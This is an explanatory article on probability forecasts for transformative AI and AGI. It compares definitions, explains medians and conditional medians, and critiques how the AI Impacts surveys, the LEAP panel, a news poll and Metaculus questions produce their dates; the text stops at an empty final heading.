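# Probability Estimates for Transformative AI and How They Relate to AGI Timelines

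## What transformative AI and AGI mean, and what a timeline forecast states

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a probability that it will arrive by a certain date. TAI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of its design or how narrow its skills are. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of tasks, whether or not it changes the world. Writers often use the terms interchangeably, and their dates run from the late 2020s to the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of this apparent disagreement to definitions, but adds that people who share the same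 definition and data still reach very different dates.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" (TAI) goes back to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much attention AI deserved. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described TAI as AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He chose these revolutions because he thought they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

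That wording leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a longer definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
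- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. The longer definition, which refers to jobs and wages, is a capability test and comes close to some definitions of AGI. A forecaster who uses it can therefore count TAI as having arrived before much has changed outside the laboratory.

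In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to reduce the ambiguity by distinguishing three levels of transformative change. Change at every level is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it, but the levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. "Narrowly transformative AI" changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative AI" changes most important parts of life and raises productivity across the economy, as electricity did. "Radically transformative AI" changes the long-run trend in measures of human progress and well-being, and its only precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

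"Transformative AI" (TAI) can refer to two very different predictions, because Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative AI. Someone who gives TAI a 50 percent chance by 2035 may be predicting a change on the scale of electricity or one on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy published a separate note to stress that it meant something much larger than what people usually call "transformative technologies". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also observe that historians do not confidently attribute either the agricultural or the industrial revolution to a single technology. TAI might also be a cluster of systems, in which case it would have no single launch date.

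TAI can also be defined by economic growth instead of historical comparison. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of growth. If world output grows at 3 percent a year, it doubles in about 23 years; at 30 percent it doubles in under three. Confusingly, other economic thresholds are used to define AGI. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, an overview from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists world growth of 10 percent a year and profits of $100 billion. Growth of 10 percent would be extraordinary, doubling output in about seven years, but it is only a third of the tenfold standard. The profit threshold is far weaker, since one company could earn that much while the rest of the economy barely changed. Growth figures can also miss changes Karnofsky meant to include, such as a leap in surveillance that could entrench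 a government for generations without much effect on output.

### Three criteria for AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Impacts surveys, which poll thousands of AI researchers, use a stricter threshold called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same name for an easier threshold, a machine that does most professions as well as a typical person. Another criterion excludes physical work. *Broad Timelines* (Toby Ord, 2026) cites a question that three forecasters answered in 2023, about when AI could replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs.

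Suppose a system can do any job a person can do from a laptop, at expert level and for less money, but cannot control a robot. Suppose also that these jobs account for 40 percent of all wages.

| Criterion | Does the imagined system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | No, if wages measure value: 40 percent is less than most |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | No: it cannot lay bricks or lift a patient |
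| 99 percent of fully remote jobs | Yes |

If the wage share rose to 60 percent, the system would pass OpenAI's test without having improved. If it cost more than the people it replaces, it would fail the survey's test even on the tasks it does perfectly. OpenAI's definition also includes "highly autonomous", so a version that needed a person to check its work every hour might fail that test at any wage share. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

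AGI may already exist if the criterion is loose enough. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best current systems qualify. He would use a stricter criterion, but he accepts that the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but much harder to locate once climbers are in the mist.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

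Definitions also differ in which stage of AI progress they refer to, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. *Capability existence* is when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when organisations have built that ability into widely used products and workflows. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be right.

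All the criteria in the table concern capability existence. So does top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's term for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Full automation of labour (FAOL), another milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, is harder to classify. It is worded as the point when machines *could* do every occupation, which suggests a capability, but Sarma and colleagues read it as also requiring economic deployment.

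Definitions of TAI refer to different stages. Karnofsky's short definition and the growth thresholds refer to societal transformation. His longer definition refers partly to capability existence, as does that of the research group Epoch, which defines TAI as AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Convergence Analysis, another research group, notes that the literature on TAI's arrival generally concerns the date it is developed, which may differ from the date it transforms society.

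Whether TAI comes before or after AGI depends on how TAI is defined. If TAI means a system that could transform the world, it may come before AGI, because a less general system might be enough. If TAI means a transformation already under way, and AGI is what causes it, then TAI comes after AGI by however long deployment takes. History is only a loose guide to that lag. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. But signing up for ChatGPT is much easier than reorganising a factory, so its user count is evidence only about the speed of adoption.

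### Why some forecasters chose TAI as the target

Karnofsky favored the concept of TAI because it set aside questions that don't bear on impact, such as whether a machine has human-like emotions. He also thought a transformation could come about in many ways, some of which would not require copying all or even most of what human brains do, and this affected his view of how soon one might come. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued that terms like AGI are poorly defined and draw attention to how human-like a system is, when its consequences matter more.

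In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2021) called one such route PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA means one or more AI systems that together automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

Ord defends a loose, impact-based target on practical grounds. People who want to know how long they have to prepare would need a second forecast to get from "99 percent of remote jobs" to the events they care about. A precise criterion can also depend on trivial details, such as whether humans keep the last 1 percent of remote jobs for reasons of legal responsibility. A commenter on his essay objected that his own examples of transformative thresholds, such as the point when AI could take over from humanity, are no easier to observe, and that people could argue for years about whether one had been crossed.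 Ord agreed that they are vague and said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. The objection seems right for scoring forecasts, since a forecast can't be scored if people can't tell whether its threshold has been crossed.

Writers also do not always keep transformative AI and AGI separate. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek compare the coming economic change to the Industrial Revolution, but they describe AI that matches or exceeds human cognition across virtually all domains, which is AGI under almost any definition.

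### A probability for something that happens once

Nobody can rerun the century many times and count how often TAI turns up by 2036. A probability for a one-off event expresses how strongly a particular person expects it, given what that person knows. Bets are one way to give the number some content. Someone who puts 10 percent on TAI by 2036 should value a ticket that pays out if TAI arrives by then about as much as a ticket that pays out if a blind draw from ten balls, one of them red, produces the red one. (This sets aside the awkward question of what the winnings would be worth after a transformation.)

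A single outcome does little to prove such a forecast right or wrong. If one forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent, the event happening favours the second by five to one, while its not happening favours the first by 90 to 50, or less than two to one. Accuracy is easier to judge over many forecasts, because about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance will happen. Nobody has a record of that kind for TAI or AGI, so forecasters can be judged only by their records on other questions.

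A probability alone also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in it. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, but highly confident only that it would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

### Reading a timeline

A timeline gives one such probability for each date. Plotted as a cumulative curve, it shows the chance that the event will have happened by each year, so the curve never falls. Here is an invented example.

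| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 6% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 66% |
| 2041–2060 | 10% (0.5% a year) | 76% |
| 2061–2100 | 4% (0.1% a year) | 80% |
| Never | 20% | – |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 20 percent. The median, the date by which half the probability has accumulated, is the end of 2032. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided. Arrival cannot come earlier than now but can be late by any amount, so much of the probability is spread across later years, none of which is as likely as 2028.

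TAI may never arrive, as Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote to his 2021 essay. In the table's figures, the curve levels off at 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent probability of "never". Some forecasters therefore report a conditional median, which assumes that the event happens at all. Here, the conditional median falls during 2031, when the curve passes 40 percent (half of 80), more than a year before the ordinary median. A forecaster who gave "never" 60 percent would have no ordinary median, because the curve would not reach 50 percent, but could still report a conditional median that sounded quite soon.

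An 80 percent interval runs from the date when the curve reaches 10 percent to the date when it reaches 90 percent. The invented curve never reaches 90 percent, so its interval starts in 2028 and has no end. Conditional on arrival, the interval runs from 2028 to about 2052, and the forecaster still allows a one in five chance that the date falls outside it.

The figures also change as time passes. Suppose 2028 ends with no arrival and the forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster must then scale the remaining 80 points of probability up to 100, which moves the median five years later, to the end of 2037, and raises the probability of "never" from 20 to 25 percent. The original table already implied these changes, though they would look like a change of mind to a newspaper reader.

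Real timelines have much the same shape. Ord reproduces a distribution for TED-AI from Kokotajlo, who is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. It peaks in 2028, with a 27 percent chance of arrival by then, and has a median of 2030 and an 80 percent interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an interval from three to 100 years away. He suspects that most people take a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

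Something similar happened to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The year in its title was close to a mode. Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo was pushing back his prediction. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained that the articles had compared the old modal year with a new model's output at median parameters. That output comes from a single run with every input at its middle value, and it can differ considerably from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The inputs were also those of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, not Kokotajlo's own. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

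## How researchers' probabilities are elicited in surveys and panels

Kokotajlo's median is one person's judgement, whereas surveys combine the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people into one curve. The resulting date depends on what the respondents believe, but also on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates look similar to recent estimates, but the poll used an older definition of HLMI that is easier to meet because it covers most professions instead of every task.

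### The AI Impacts survey, from invitation to curve

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and describes the procedure.

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading venues. In 2022 they used the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, which raised the number of participants from 738 to 2,778. They offer payment and reveal little about the survey's contents in the invitation, so that people with strong views on AI's future have no special reason to take part. To keep the survey short, each participant gets a random selection of topics. As a result, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question in 2023 but only 774 answered the one on full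 automation of labour.

Questions about dates come in two formats, and chance decides which one a participant gets for the whole survey:

- With *fixed probabilities*, participants say how many years must pass before they would put the chance of the milestone at 10, 50 and 90 percent.
- With *fixed years*, participants give the chance that the milestone will arrive within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

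Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a cumulative curve. Grace and colleagues fill in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, which starts at the present and has a long tail into the future. Its density at *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the curve's shape and *θ* stretches it in time. With only these two parameters, the curve usually can't match all three points exactly, but it often comes close. For example, if a respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 reaches those probabilities at 5, 20 and 53 years.

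The same curve puts the chance of arrival within a century above 99 percent, although the respondent gave no estimate for that period. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 percent, so someone who suspects that HLMI will never arrive can express that doubt only as a later date. The HLMI question also tells participants to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The survey's HLMI date is therefore closer to a median conditional on HLMI eventually arriving and science continuing without major disruption than to an unconditional median.

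The last step is to average the fitted curves. For each future year, the organisers take the mean of everyone's probabilities:

F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_N(*t*)] / N

The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the median respondent's own median. If one person gives 90 percent by 2040 and another gives 5 percent, the average is 47.5 percent, so the headline date falls soon after 2040, even though the two strongly disagree about how likely arrival is by then.

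Averaging also gives a minority a lot of influence over the early part of the curve. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027. The same average would result if one respondent in ten were certain of arrival by then and the other nine ruled it out. The real answers were less extreme, but they varied widely. The published chart shows a narrower confidence band around the 2023 average than around the 2022 average, and Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, not growing agreement among respondents.

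Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that another analyst could make different choices at both steps. The choice of curve should matter most for distant dates. In 2023 the average forecast for full automation of labour reached 50 percent 93 years out, but the fixed-years format, which half the sample received, usually stops at 50 years. For respondents in that half who gave less than 50 percent at the last date, the median was extrapolated from the fitted curve.

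### Two formats, two dates

People who answer in the fixed-years format give later dates. In 2023, their answers implied a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group. The combined estimate for both groups was 24 years.

The simplest gamma curve (*k* = 1) illustrates the size of that difference. Its chance of arrival is the same every year until the event happens, so a median of 17 years means a 56 percent chance within 20 years, while a median of 34 years means a 33 percent chance.

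Because people received the formats at random, the groups should hold much the same views, and the format itself must cause most of the difference. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022 but don't establish why the format matters. Perhaps people who see 10, 20 and 50 years take them as the sensible range and spread their probability across it, while people who must name a year for 90 percent feel pressed to choose one within their own lifetimes.

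The 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI date moved from 2022 to 2023. This doesn't mean that format caused the shift, since both rounds mixed the two formats. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. But a difference of a decade between two different surveys could easily come from how they asked the question.

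### The results of four rounds

Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports the dates from the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, 21 months after respondents answered. The earlier dates come from Grace and colleagues.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
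| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(For 2022, AI Impacts' first write-up, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), gave 2059 for HLMI, and Portfolio repeats that figure.)

The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moved 13 years earlier in 2023, and then moved another five years earlier. The 2023 survey took place in October, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The dates for full automation of labour varied more, moving 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. They deserve less weight as a measure of changing opinion because they are based on fewer respondents and more extrapolation.

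The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour has narrowed in years since 2022, but not as a multiple of the time to HLMI. Respondents placed full automation 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024.

### Why full automation of labour comes so much later

A gap in this direction is odd because HLMI is about every *task*, FAOL is about every *occupation*, and occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most slightly later if combining tasks into a job is itself difficult. FAOL's wording is also slightly more lenient, because it requires only that such machines "could be built".

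The 2098 date for FAOL is a forecast of when machines could do every job, so the time employers take to adopt them doesn't explain it. Both definitions in the questionnaire include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude work such as jury service, in which being human is itself an advantage. Sarma and colleagues interpret FAOL as including adoption time in their RAND report, which conflicts with this wording.

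Respondents may still have answered as if the question were about adoption. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions, and one short instruction may not be enough to make respondents ignore these. If the RAND researchers, who were studying the survey closely, thought the question was about deployment, some participants in a hurry probably did too. AI Impacts was more explicit about a separate set of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. For those, it defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to, but it gave no such definition in the FAOL question.

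The preceding questions may also explain the difference. Before giving a date for FAOL, participants gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and date that too. They therefore reached the FAOL question having just thought of a hard case and given it a late date. Participants who got the HLMI question had no such preparation, and some may have pictured a system that does most things very well without looking for a task it would fail. If so, both groups could have misjudged their own views, because the HLMI group overlooked the hardest cases and the FAOL group gave them too much weight.

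The survey asked respondents to assume undisturbed science only for HLMI, so anyone who worried about war or economic collapse had reason to give FAOL a later date. That would widen the gap between the two forecasts, but the effect seems too small to explain much of it. In 2023, the average dates for a 10 percent chance were already ten years apart (2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL). Respondents would have had to consider a serious disruption very likely and very near to produce a gap that large.

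A difference between the two groups is the least plausible explanation. AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to either the HLMI or the FAOL question, according to the summary in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Chance differences between samples of 1,714 and 774 people would not produce a gap of decades in the same direction four times in a row.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They also tried to date human-level performance indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they entered it. Assuming a constant rate of progress, the median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI answers are better, because each projection covers only one area of AI, and the date for "every task" depends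 on the last area to reach human level. A more direct test would be to swap the introductions to the two questions at random and measure how far the dates move.

There is no good reason to quote one date without the other. When AI Impacts announced the 2022 results, it described its own headline figure as biased because that figure left out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski recommends pooling the two questions. The pooled median must fall between the two separate medians, which for 2024 were 2042 and 2098. Pooling uses all the answers, but it produces a date that fits neither group and hides the conflict between them. It would be misleading to call either 2042 or 2098 "the" view of AI researchers, because the question's wording moves the median by half a century.

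### Who answers, and who doesn't

Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 17 percent took part in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. In the fourth round, according to Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 percent. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Low response rates are common. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent and would predict about 10 percent for an invitation list of more than 20,000. Low rates can still bias the results. Suppose that the 15 percent who answer put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50 percent on average, and that the other 85 percent would have said 40. The average for the whole group would then be 41.5 percent. Because most of the group didn't answer, the true average depends mainly on opinions the survey didn't collect.

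A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the third round, argued that many AI researchers don't seem worried about the technology's risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Grace and colleagues did look for this kind of bias. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts and campaigners are unlikely to have dominated the sample. This is decent evidence against the cruder forms of bias, but it can't exclude a modest difference of opinion between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

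The survey's dates also depend on who is invited. In the first three rounds, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a different mix of countries would have produced a different date. Portfolio adds that the fourth round probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its lists. These staff see new systems earliest and also have money and reputation tied to rapid progress. If they expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their absence makes the survey's dates later. The absence of indifferent researchers may make the dates earlier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

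### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed group of experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, in which 339 experts make forecasts every month. The institute can see whether individuals have changed their minds, as it did in 2026 with a question about AI's impact by 2040. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so it can compare only the answers of different groups.

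LEAP also defines experts more broadly, without limiting them to people who have recently published papers on machine learning. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a round with 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also includes two comparison groups, members of the American public and superforecasters, whom the institute selects for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

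Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel answered a question about AGI, with results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, supposing that it happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

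- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post gives a shorter definition: the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires more skill, is vaguer about breadth, and sets no limit on cost. The answers are more likely based on the two-part definition, which accompanies the results, but a reader who has seen only the footnote would have a different event in mind.

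The median expert put the probability of agreement before 2100 at 80 percent. If it does happen, experts gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

LEAP's target is in most respects easier than HLMI. It excludes physical work, and a system can meet it while failing a tenth of the tasks and costing more than the people it outperforms. Yet the experts' date of 2050 is later than the 2042 date that AI researchers gave for HLMI about 16 months earlier. The requirements that the system be on sale and that the panel agree could add a few years. The rest of the gap probably reflects who was asked and how the organisers combined the answers, since LEAP uses the median expert's figure and AI Impacts averages whole probability curves. Comparing the two dates without accounting for these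 differences would suggest that AI will master physical work before cognitive work.

### From a conditional median to an ordinary one

The median of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, and the experts gave a 20 percent chance that it won't. The overall probability for a given year is therefore the conditional probability multiplied by 0.8.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
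|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore imply a 40 percent chance by 2050, not 50 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent, the ordinary median, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts the median in 2057, about seven years after the published date.

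The calculation is only approximate, because 80 percent and 2050 are medians taken separately across the experts, and they need not belong to the same person. An invented panel of three shows how this can go wrong:

| Expert | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

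Multiplying the two medians gives 40 percent, but the median of the three experts' own overall probabilities is 30 percent. The two methods would give the same result if ranking the experts by how probable they thought AGI was and by how soon they expected it produced the same order. This may be roughly true of real panelists, since those who are optimistic about one tend to be optimistic about the other. The exact method is to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median, which requires the individual responses.

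The institute's wording suggests that 2039 and 2065 are the middle expert's own quartiles. If so, the range shows how unsure a typical panelist is, but not how much panelists disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all LEAP questions, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the total variation, so the spread of opinion on the panel is likely a good deal wider than 26 years. The AI Impacts curve combines both kinds of variation, which is one reason it is so spread out.

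### What it means to let the panel decide

Because the question asks whether most panelists *will agree* that AGI exists, the institute can score the forecasts by polling the panel in 2039. But each answer then mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2045 but expects the experts to argue about it until 2050 should answer 2050. The 20 percent left over after 2100 likewise combines the possibilities that AGI never comes, that it comes in the next century, and that it comes but most panelists don't agree that it has.

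An earlier LEAP question shows how easily the two kinds of belief can be confused. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what *share of the panel* would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the average answers as if they were probabilities, giving rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance.

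A predicted share is not a probability, and experts with very different beliefs about AI can predict nearly the same share. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23 percent of colleagues will misjudge it as rapid, would answer 23 percent while giving the rapid scenario no chance. Another expert might give rapid progress a 20 percent chance, expect 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it came, and expect 5 percent to see it even if it didn't. That expert would answer 22 percent (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5).

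The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and argued that many panelists had probably misread the question too, because it was long and complicated and didn't remind them at the end what to estimate. If so, the 23 percent averages some people's probabilities with other people's predictions of a vote, and rewording the report can't separate them. The institute corrected its description of the result, but defended using questions it can score and said the error didn't affect the report's main findings. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions for scoring. That seems the better design, because answers to the direct question would be forecasts about AI rather than about a vote.

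The AGI question of 2026 avoids the worst of this problem. It specifies a threshold of more than half the panel, so the answer is the probability that an event will occur. But it still depends on the future panel, whose membership and standards may both have changed by 2050 or 2065.

### Ticking a box for a range of years

Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 and asked them to choose among ranges of years rather than give probabilities. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent of the researchers thought AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years,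 and 3.9 percent thought it impossible.

In total, 66 percent chose an answer of five years or less, and the median answer was three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. This is far earlier than LEAP's 2050 or AI Impacts' 2042, but the definition is much looser, since it requires a "wide range" of tasks rather than every task, as HLMI does, and has no condition on cost.

The 66 percent is a share of respondents, each of whom ticked one box, not the probability of AGI by 2031. If all 103 had thought AGI only slightly more likely than not to arrive within five years, they might all have ticked a box in that period, and the poll would have shown 100 percent. The sample is also small. The 22.3 percent who think AGI is already here are 23 people, and that figure would have a margin of error of about eight points either way even if the sample were random.

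In the same poll, 54 of the 103 respondents (52.4 percent) said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that AGI will arrive within five years or already exists. At least 19 must have given both answers. Either they expect the breakthrough very soon, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

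## Forecasting platforms, individual forecasters and market prices

Unlike the Cybernews poll, forecasting platforms score their participants' predictions. Metaculus, a website founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, collects probabilities from anyone who signs up and grades them once the answer is known. Grading only works if readers can agree afterwards on what happened, so Metaculus's AGI questions replace the idea of general intelligence with a list of tests.

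### Two lists of tests

The older question, open since January 2020, asks for the first "weakly general" AI system. One system must manage four things, all of them easy for a typical graduate:

- It passes a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people.
- It scores at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common sense.
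- It beats three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms.

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the skills must belong to one system, which must also be able to explain what it is doing. A chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program therefore does not count. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developer can settle the question.

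The second question, on the "first general AI system", has stricter criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money trading site, repeats the first test, a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try hard to identify the machine. The system must also control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects (at least 75 percent in each and 90 percent on average), and solve 90 percent of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

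Neither list matches the definitions of AGI that surveys use. The laptop worker from the first section, which can do any remote job but can't control a robot, would fail the second list. A system that passed that list might still be useless at running a project for a month. The weaker list limits how many SAT papers a model can have seen in training, which has little to do with intelligence. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten, so a developer might have to train a special model to meet this condition, and no developer has an obvious reason to do so.

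### The community forecast

On a Metaculus date question, each forecaster builds a probability distribution from up to five bell-shaped curves and can leave some probability beyond the last date offered. Metaculus excludes bots and publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so therefore carry half the weight. This lets the published forecast respond to news, but it also means that the forecast depends on far fewer people than the headcount suggests.

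The newest medians below are from Metaculus on 26 October 2026. The medians next to them are from a year earlier and come from the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Question | Median, 30 October 2025 | Median, 26 October 2026 | Middle half of the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
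| First general AI system | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

The forecast date for the harder milestone moved more than two and a half years closer, while the date for the easier one moved by six weeks. This difference is less surprising if the date for the easier milestone depends largely on when someone runs the tests, rather than only on what AI can do.

The range for the weaker system also starts in the past, since on 26 October the forecast still gave a 25 percent chance to dates before 23 September. Some forecasters probably hadn't updated their forecasts. Others may have chosen past dates because they think an existing system already qualifies. Metaculus resolves such questions to the date when a system met the criteria, even if the decision comes later.

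### Forecasts of explosive growth

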